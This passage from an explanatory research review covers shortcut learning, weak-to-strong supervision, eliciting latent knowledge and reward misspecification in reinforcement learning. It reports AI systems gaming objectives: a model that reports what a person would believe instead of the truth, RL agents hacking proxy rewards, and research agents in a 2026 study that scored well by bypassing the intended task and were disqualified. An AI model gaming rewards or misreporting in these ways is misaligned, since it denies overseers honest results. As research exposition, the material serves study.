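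The representation is only partly responsible for this failure. The classifier's training set has the flaw that DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated, so a classifier trained on any representation that encodes an image's source would tend to use that source. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't run this test with another encoder, so their result shows that pretraining on a large medical collection didn't prevent the failure, but not that PubMedCLIP was worse than the alternatives.

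### Logos on trucks and people with fish

Kauffmann and colleagues compared more models on ImageNet pictures. They trained linear classifiers on the representations of CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and an ordinary supervised network. The classifiers had to distinguish eight kinds of truck in one task and sixteen kinds of fish in the other.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks with a logo added | Fish | Fish pictured with people |
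|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Some of ImageNet's garbage truck pictures have a written logo in the lower left corner, and BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on it when judging two such pictures similar. The researchers then added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures of trucks. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 pictures, and 55.1% of its remaining errors were pictures wrongly classified as garbage trucks. For the other models, that share was below 15%. Because only the logo changed, this is good evidence that the classifier built on CLIP used it.

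In pictures of people holding fish, all three models trained without labels gave weight to the person. CLIP focused on the face, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins focused on the body. The last column of the table covers only pictures with people, reweighted so that no kind of fish dominates. The drops in this column are harder to interpret than the logo result, because SimCLR did no better on fish without people (78.4%). Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on pictures with people (75.6%) than on pictures without them (81.1%).

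In over 70% of their mistakes, the classifiers using SimCLR and Barlow Twins wrongly predicted one of the six kinds of fish most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. This suggests that the classifiers treated the presence of a person as evidence for those fish, although nobody tested this by editing the people out of the pictures.

### The method or the data

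Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these faults come more from the learning method than from the data. One of their reasons is that different methods led to different faults. CLIP responded to logos, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins did not. However, CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web and SimCLR on ImageNet, so their data differed as well as their methods.

Kauffmann and colleagues' experiments on factory inspection better separate the effect of the method from that of the data. A simple detector, D2Neighbors, flags a product as defective if its photograph is far from photographs of sound products. They tried three formulas for distance on the same photographs, then switched to a smoother way of shrinking the test images. The F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.74 when the formula added up absolute differences between pixels, from 0.92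 to 0.80 with squared differences, and from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers. The detector had partly relied on fine-grained noise that the smoother images lacked, and the higher powers were less affected because they gave small differences less weight. The data were identical for all three formulas, so the method did make a difference here.

The evidence on the fish pictures is weaker. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the focus on people to cropping, because a person in the centre of a photograph appears in most crops and is enough to match them. They didn't test this by training a version of the model with different crops. The explanation also depends on people posing in the middle of the picture with their catch.

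The supervised network, which focused on the fish, also learned from ImageNet, but with labels that named the fish. SimCLR learned only that two crops of a photograph count as the same. The method, as Kauffmann and colleagues use the term, therefore includes a human decision about what the model should treat as equivalent.

### Repairing CLIP

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. A feature map is the grid of activations that one filter produces across an image. Removing five raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original pictures at 85.2%. This result also supports the claim that the text features caused the errors. Removing twenty was worse than removing five, with accuracy at 81.2% on both sets.

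Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the shared model because doing so once takes less work than correcting every classifier built on it. But a feature that is a fault for one task can be necessary for another. Radford and colleagues list reading text among CLIP's abilities, and an engineer who wants to classify road signs needs that ability. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the repaired CLIP only on trucks.

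### Why unlabelled data leave the intended factors open

A model cannot find the real properties of the world from the data alone without further assumptions, even if this would avoid the human biases that alterations and captions may bring in. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved this for disentangled representations, which give each underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour, its own coordinate.

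The proof builds a second set of factors that explains the data equally well. Suppose size z₁ and colour z₂ are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and have exactly the same distribution as size and colour. A program that draws pictures from size and colour can be rewritten to take u₁ and u₂, convert them back to size and colour, and draw the same pictures equally often. Even with unlimited pictures, no one could tell which program drew them. Yet changing u₁ alone changes both size and colour. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether or not the factors are normally distributed.

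The theorem covers arbitrary data, and the researchers accept that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models using six of them on seven image datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

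People also couldn't identify the good models without labels. When they chose settings for their score on one dataset, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials on that dataset, but in only 59.3% of trials on a different one.

A recent reply comes from Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. If f is the function that turns factors into a picture, their first assumption is that

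(∂f/∂zᵢ)·(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for any two different factors,

so changing one factor alters the picture in a direction at right angles to the change from any other. They add a technical condition on how factors interact. The second assumption is that every combination of factor values can occur. If size and colour each range freely from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a square. The mixed coordinates u₁ and u₂ turn the square onto its corner, so the range of one depends on the value of the other, and the second assumption rules them out.

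Simon and colleagues prove that under these conditions the factors can be recovered without labels, except for their order and the scale of each, even if they are correlated. In tests on artificial data, models without the right-angle constraint failed to find the factors, while models with it often recovered them almost perfectly. When they replaced the part of a standard image model that indirectly enforces the constraint, one disentanglement score on a set of simple 3D shapes fell from 0.53 to 0.18.

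Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the impossibility result, though they present it as a challenge. They make two assumptions, and Locatello and colleagues ruled out only learning without any. The properties people care about may not satisfy those assumptions. In ImageNet's fish pictures, for example, a person often covers part of the scene, and whether someone is holding the fish depends on the species, since people don't pose holding great white sharks.

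Theory about SimCLR has a similar gap. Reizinger and colleagues describe a proof that SimCLR's loss recovers the underlying factors if the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and the alterations disturb them equally in every direction. Heavy crops do not meet the second condition.

### Filtering the text a language model reads

Language models also learn from unlabelled data that people have selected. Developers commonly remove toxic text before pretraining, which requires someone to define what counts as toxic. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes one such filter, which draws on 600,000 samples scored for safety. Two systems score each text, and the filter uses the score that indicates more danger. This catches more harmful text, but a false alarm from either system marks a harmless text as unsafe. The developers also had harmful passages rewritten with an explanation of the harm, to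 keep useful information such as historical facts.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested what happens without such a filter. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, each on the same amount of filtered web text plus posts from the online forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

The models trained on unfiltered text gave more toxic replies. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of each model's replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 41.4 for the model trained only on filtered text and 49.5 for the one trained with 10% 4chan posts.

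Toxicity became slightly easier to detect from the model's internal activations. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to each attention head, a component that moves information between words. With 25% 4chan posts in the training data, average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with none, and probes on more heads reached high accuracy.

The difference was larger when Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of the 30 chosen heads. Steering also makes a model worse at predicting text in general, which they measured by its loss on ordinary web pages, where lower is better.

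| Training data | Steering | Toxicity | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered text only | none | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Filtered text only | weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| Filtered text only | strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan posts | none | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan posts | weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan posts | medium | 8.2 | 2.85 |

At a similar loss, the model trained with 4chan posts was far less toxic after steering than the model trained on filtered text. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the filtered model. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers also worked better on the model with 10% 4chan posts, lowering its toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model without them.

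Li and colleagues suggest that a model which rarely sees toxic text encodes toxicity in a direction that overlaps with unrelated features, so steering along that direction also changes those features. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap fell as they added examples of a rare feature. They didn't measure the overlap directly in Olmo-1B, and a one-point gain in probe accuracy seems small compared with the change in steering. The steering results show that the chosen directions affect the output, but they don't establish that steering worked better because there was less overlap.

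## Language models trained on a supervisor's systematic mistakes

Pretraining usually gives a language model features for the things that fine-tuning labels later describe. If those labels contain a systematic mistake, such as marking every confident-sounding answer as true, training on them will change the model's answers. It might also destroy the features that separate true statements from false ones, or leave them intact and change only which features determine the output. In the second case, researchers may still be able to recover the right answer.

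### Pointing at a concept with flawed labels

Wentworth (2020) argued in *Alignment By Default* that pretraining might supply concepts good enough for flawed labels to work. For example, the exact position of each cell in a tree makes no predictable difference to anything far away, so a network with limited capacity does better to store "tree" than each cell's position. Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction. Image networks of many designs have a single neuron or direction for trees, and Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would encode human values about as simply.

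Labels are only a proxy for what people want. But if a model already has a simple feature that represents what people want, using that feature is an easy way to match most of the labels, and training may lead the model to use it. The labels have to be accurate enough to identify the right concept, yet too noisy for the model to learn how people actually produced them. Wentworth warned that there may be no labels that meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the simple feature exists, and the whole path about a 10% chance.

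Even a rare systematic mistake is easy to detect unless the random noise is very heavy. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 statements true or false and makes a systematic mistake on ten of them, and random slips then flip 10% of all labels. The explanations "the label is the truth" and "the label is what the supervisor would say" give the same prediction on the other 990 items. Of the ten labels where they differ, about nine repeat the mistake and one is correct because a slip reversed it. These labels are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as likely under the second explanation. If slips flip 40% of labels, about six of the ten repeat the mistake and the ratio is only 1.5², or 2.25.

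Training doesn't weigh explanations in this way, and a network may learn to use whichever feature is easiest. But a reader of the essay pointed out that "what people say about values" is probably an easy feature too. A model that predicts text well should have several such concepts, one for each group of people, and labels based on what people say will fit one of these concepts better than they fit the values themselves. Wentworth agreed, and gave this as the reason to expect alignment by default to fail even if natural abstractions exist.

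### A model that reports what a person would believe

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had made a similar prediction in *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an earlier essay on the website Arbital. He considered systems trained to reproduce people's labels for which scenes contain humans, and expected more sophisticated systems to converge on the labels, including the wrong ones, rather than on which scenes "really" contain humans.

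*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes how a model could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes. Suppose a model predicts what happens in a guarded room, and people train it to answer questions about the room by checking its answers against camera footage. If a thief feeds the camera a picture of the undisturbed room, people will mark "nothing is missing" as correct. The model can fit these labels by predicting what a person who saw the footage would believe, a strategy called the human simulator. A model that reports its own best prediction about the room matches the labels only when the footage is reliable.

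Deleting the doubtful labels would not solve the problem, because both strategies fit all the remaining labels. Which one the model learns would then depend on which one training finds more easily. Validation data likewise can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended feature when the two always agree. Christiano and his co-authors therefore proposed looking inside the model for a pattern of activations that tracks the truth even when the output doesn't. Researchers would have to find the pattern using questions that people can check, then rely on it for the rest.

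### Right answers for Alice, wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models on questions for which they knew both the correct answer and the mistaken one. They made 12 datasets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each, which gave 96 models. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a rule with a systematic error if it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob's label was "true" only if the stated sum was the right answer with its first digit increased by one.

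Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. A probe can succeed on Alice's questions by finding a direction for either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, but on Bob's questions the two can differ. There, probes in the middle layers mostly still matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. To choose a layer without using Bob's questions, they took the earliest one where the probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing.

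The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the best one reached an AUROC of 0.79. Measured against the correct labels, a probe trained on Bob's false labels scored 0.53 and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the difference.

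The best evidence that learning Bob's mistakes did not overwrite the model's knowledge of the truth comes from a probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own questions. Even at the final layer, right before the model gave a false answer, the truth was almost as readable as it was for Alice's questions (AUROC of 0.862 versus 0.867).

However, the same fine-tuning also taught the models to answer correctly for Alice, so it rewarded them for keeping track of the truth. A model trained only on Bob's labels would not get this reward. How much the weights change may also matter. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned most of the models with LoRA, which makes only a small, restricted change to each weight matrix. When they let all the weights change, the share recovered by the best probe in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% across the seven models they compared.

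Reading the truth from a layer also doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers tested this by changing activations along the probes' directions. Changes along the difference between average activations on true and false examples affected the output far more than changes along the direction found by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe.

### A weak model as the supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger pretrained model on only those labels. The small model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. Its mistakes are systematic because they depend on which examples are difficult for it.

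The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The student was a linear classifier trained on a frozen DINO model. It reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or about 58%. A larger DINO model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels but had a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered only 42% of its gap.

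Among language models, students almost always outperformed their supervisors. When GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 text classification tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Students did worst when trained as reward models on ChatGPT's preference data, usually recovering only about 10%. Because this task depends most directly on human judgement, Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

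The students also learned some of the mistakes. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training set. The image classifiers described earlier became less accurate as they memorised individual wrong labels over many passes. A student that sees each example only once can't memorise much this way, so it must have been learning the pattern in the supervisor's errors. On the text tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

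To make the student less dependent on its supervisor, Burns and colleagues mixed its own opinion into the training target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the weak model assigns a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student's prediction leans towards "true". With α = 0.75, the training target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, which is closer to the student's answer. Training on such targets raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student. It sometimes hurt performance when the two models were close in ability, presumably because the student's prediction was then no better than the supervisor's label.

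The method would work poorly if training on weak labels erased what the student model had already learned, and a probing experiment suggests that it did not. On a subset of the text tasks, linear probes trained with correct labels on the original model's final activations averaged 72% accuracy. After fine-tuning on weak labels, the same kind of probe averaged 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the activations. Most of the weak labels were correct, so they also carried information about the task, and a supervisor who was wrong more often might not have this effect.

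### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake while holding the error rate fixed. They trained weak supervisors on only some of the values in a language model's activations on science questions. The students received all the values, so they could reproduce their supervisors' mistakes exactly, and they were barely more accurate than the supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped the same share of labels at random, the students were much more accurate than the labels they learned from.

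In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to each prompt that gave the weak model's answer, so the strong model could match its training labels by copying that answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The method that mixes in the strong model's own predictions reached 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The strong model had the same pretraining in both cases, so its existing knowledge didn't keep it from learning the weak model's errors when copying was easy.

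In the ordinary experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to fit them. This is encouraging if it reflects a general tendency toward correct answers, but the larger models may simply have lacked features for predicting a small model's mistakes.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a more exact account. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed representations and separate each model's representation into a principal part, whose patterns carry over to new data, and a remainder that mostly helps to fit individual training examples. If y is the list of correct labels for n examples, the harm from weak supervision is approximately

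‖Pₛ(I − P_w)y‖² / n

Here P_w keeps the part of the labels y that the weak model can express with its principal representation, so (I − P_w)y is the weak model's error. Pₛ keeps the part of that error that the strong model can express with its own principal representation. The strong model therefore inherits a mistake only if that representation can express it.

In their simplest example, the correct answer y is a random number with variance 1. The strong model's representation contains y itself, while the weak model's contains √η·y + √(1−η)·ζ, where ζ is unrelated noise. The weak model's error on each example is then

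(1 − η)·y − √(η(1 − η))·ζ

With η = 0.6, the weak labels have an average squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The strong model has no principal feature for ζ, so only the first term carries over and its error is 0.16. It fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training, but it stores the ζ part in random features that have almost no effect on new examples.

This also explains why a systematic error can disappear. The error depends on ζ, a property of the input as the weak model represents it, which the student can't predict. If a large language model has a feature for ζ, such as a popular misconception, the same formula implies that it will learn the mistake.

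Xue and colleagues used the overlap Pₛ(I − P_w) to predict which supervisors would produce the best students, without any labels for the task. The overlap correlated strongly with the students' errors when 150 small networks supervised a model of molecules, and when 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B. In the Qwen experiment they fine-tuned the whole model, which the theory doesn't cover. Among the smaller supervisors, the overlap also predicted student performance better than model size did. This correlation is across supervisors, though, and doesn't identify which mistakes any one student will copy.

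Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that an accurate supervisor isn't necessarily a good one for students whose predictions are linear in the labels. Suppose a student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels, and its supervisor's squared error of 5 consists of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. The student's total error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can reproduce only the smaller part of the supervisor's error, but 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the supervisor's, if it can reproduce only the larger part.

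Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data can't always reveal which case applies. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, two supervisors and possible students. The squared error of the first supervisor's student is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. Only correct labels can distinguish the worlds, although a few may be enough if the remaining uncertainty is confined to a few directions.

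*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises other theories, which attribute the student's advantage to greater capacity, stronger regularisation or early stopping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, and finds that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a problem closer to the chest drains, in which a misleading cue affects both the supervisor and the unlabelled data. It proposes retraining the student on the examples about which the student is most confident.

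### Better methods in 2026

Weak-to-strong training has improved quickly on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents for five days, reached 0.97.

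One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, used the strong model's activations to check its weak teacher's labels. Without using any correct labels, the method searched the activations for a direction that gave opposite answers when the two options were swapped. It then gave more weight to training examples where this direction agreed with the weak label. The result suggests that the strong model's activations contained much of the information missing from the weak labels.

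The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from the correct labels, so they could choose methods by true accuracy, which a real weak supervisor could not do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best made results worse in coding. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gave no significant improvement. Wen and colleagues tested only one method in that trial and suspect that the signal they extracted from the base model was too weak.

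Some agents scored well without learning from the teacher. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the strong model choose it. In coding, another ran the programs against tests and took its answers from the results. The researchers disqualified these entries.

### Do weak models make human mistakes?

These experiments apply to human supervision only to the extent that a weak model's errors resemble a person's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. It also finds that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that the similarity between supervisor and student helps predict the gain from weak-to-strong training. If supervisors and students increasingly share mistakes, the gains could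 shrink, because a student can't correct an error it would have made itself.

No study yet seems to have compared a small supervisor model's mistakes with those of human annotators on the same questions. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade children label data for a strong model. They also warned that their own results may be too optimistic, partly because strong models have probably seen questions like the test questions, with correct human answers, during pretraining, whereas superhuman knowledge may never appear in that data. The DINO experiment avoids this problem because its models had never seen a class label, and its students still recovered around half of the gap.

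The other reason is that pretraining teaches language models to predict what people write. Popular misconceptions appear throughout that text, so a strong model probably has features for them before it sees them in an annotator's labels. The mistakes of a small fine-tuned model are much rarer in the text, which makes them harder to copy than the human mistakes they are meant to simulate.

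## CoinRun and rewards that fail to single out the intended goal

A hand-written reward can be misspecified, as the thermostat's was when it left out wear on the heater. Even a correct reward can fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which pursuing any of several goals earns equally high reward in training and the agent (the system that acts) learns a goal that the designer did not intend.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by how the agent scores on its training reward. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it while doing something unintended. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised still acts competently in new situations but scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Reward models and verifiers can be misspecified too, but hand-written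 rewards are easier to study because researchers can write down both the intended reward and the proxy, then measure both.

### Proxies that fail as agents improve

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine pairs of proxy and true rewards in four simulated environments. Their agents controlled cars on a highway shared with human drivers, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, dosed insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained agents on the proxy, measured the true reward, and repeated this with progressively larger networks.

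| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
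| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Average speed seems a reasonable proxy for short commutes. Small networks trained to maximize it learned to merge cars from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp and never let them merge. Suppose nine highway cars drive at 30 metres per second if no car joins them, and all ten drive at 25 if a tenth merges. Stopping the tenth car on the ramp gives an average of 27, which is higher than 25 even though that car's passengers never arrive.

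Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change in behaviour a phase transition. Results from smaller agents showed little sign of it, so extrapolating from them would have missed the problem. Training time also mattered. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell.

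The insulin case is less convincing. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin and made treatment more expensive. That is a failure for a patient who cannot afford the insulin, but many designers would have chosen the health risk as the goal.

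Checking in advance that a proxy correlates with the true reward would not have caught most of these problems. The correlation was positive in most cases, and the only negative one in the environments tested came from using average speed as the proxy in merging traffic. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one of five tasks.

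### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when training on a proxy could possibly make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its total under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

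In a version of their cleaning robot example, the robot has three policies to choose from. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. Proxy A counts only the attic, and proxy B counts the attic and the bedroom.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Proxy A is hackable because a robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. Proxy B is unhackable on these three policies because it makes and breaks some ties but never reverses the order of any two policies.

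That changes once the robot may act at random. If it flips a coin between cleaning the attic alone and cleaning the attic and bedroom, it averages 1.5 on both the true reward and proxy B. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 2 on the true reward and 1 on proxy B. The coin flip therefore scores higher on proxy B but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the policy set contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are slightly different. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy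 takes each action in each state. If the weights in two such sums differ by more than a change of scale that preserves the ranking, some small change of policy will raise one sum and lower the other.

The theorem holds regardless of how the environment responds to actions, even if one considers only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy. It does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as all policies that never act at random. For these sets, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

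A hackable proxy may still be harmless in practice, because the definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to reach it. Four of the nine proxies in the table from Pan and colleagues did no harm as networks grew. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes a narrower definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and true reward correlate. Training on the proxy counts as reward hacking only when it gives a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected rewards are not hackable in this sense.

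### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, so the reward matches the intended goal. But Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

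During training, running to the end of the level earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to collect it in the test. This incentive was small, since an agent that ignored the coin and missed it on half of those levels would lose only 1% of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and also found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

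It is unclear whether the original agents ignored the coin completely. They missed it less often than a policy for which the coin was invisible, but *CoinRun* (2023) reports a 3.63% advantage for its own standard agent and suggests that such a difference could come simply from avoiding monsters and lava.

"Reach the end" is also too simple a description of what the network learned. The training method uses two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The actor learned something like "move right", while the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Across 950 images, the critic's prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction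 peaked just before the wall.

To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d)

The first sum runs over goals R the agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed rules d that turn an observation into an action. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation requires p_agent to exceed p_device on average while the test reward is low. In a small grid world, paths heading for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for wandering paths. The calculation is impractical for larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that "low" reward has no formal definition here.

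### Features inside a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined the internal workings of another CoinRun agent. They summarised the activations of one middle layer as a few directions and checked which game images activated each direction most. Some directions responded to coins, others to buzzsaws, enemies or walls. The researchers also estimated how much each direction contributed to the critic's prediction.

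To test whether the agent used these features, they ablated one direction v at a time by editing the next layer's weights. This has the same effect as replacing the activations h with

h − v(v·h)/‖v‖².

Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and left other failures almost unchanged. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. The agent used both features, but not exclusively. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, compared with 12.76% when only the buzzsaw direction was removed, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

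The coin feature is harder to interpret because the study didn't remove the feature or move the coin. The feature did seem to affect the critic. In one frame, the network misclassified a yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. But long walls also appear at the end of every level. As Hilton and colleagues explain, if seeing the end of a level should raise the prediction by 2 points, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both fit the training levels equally well, but they give different predictions when the coin is in the middle of a level.

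In Langosco and colleagues' agent, a coin had no clear effect on the prediction. That agent used a different network and a slightly different version of the game, and it had a tenth as much training, so the two results need not conflict. But they show that finding a coin feature in a CoinRun agent is poor evidence that the agent seeks coins.

More varied training made features easier to interpret. With 100 training levels, agents completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the figures were 99% and 84%. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen. This variety did not reveal the intended goal, because the generator changed each level's layout but always put the coin at the end.

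### A maze network with two goals

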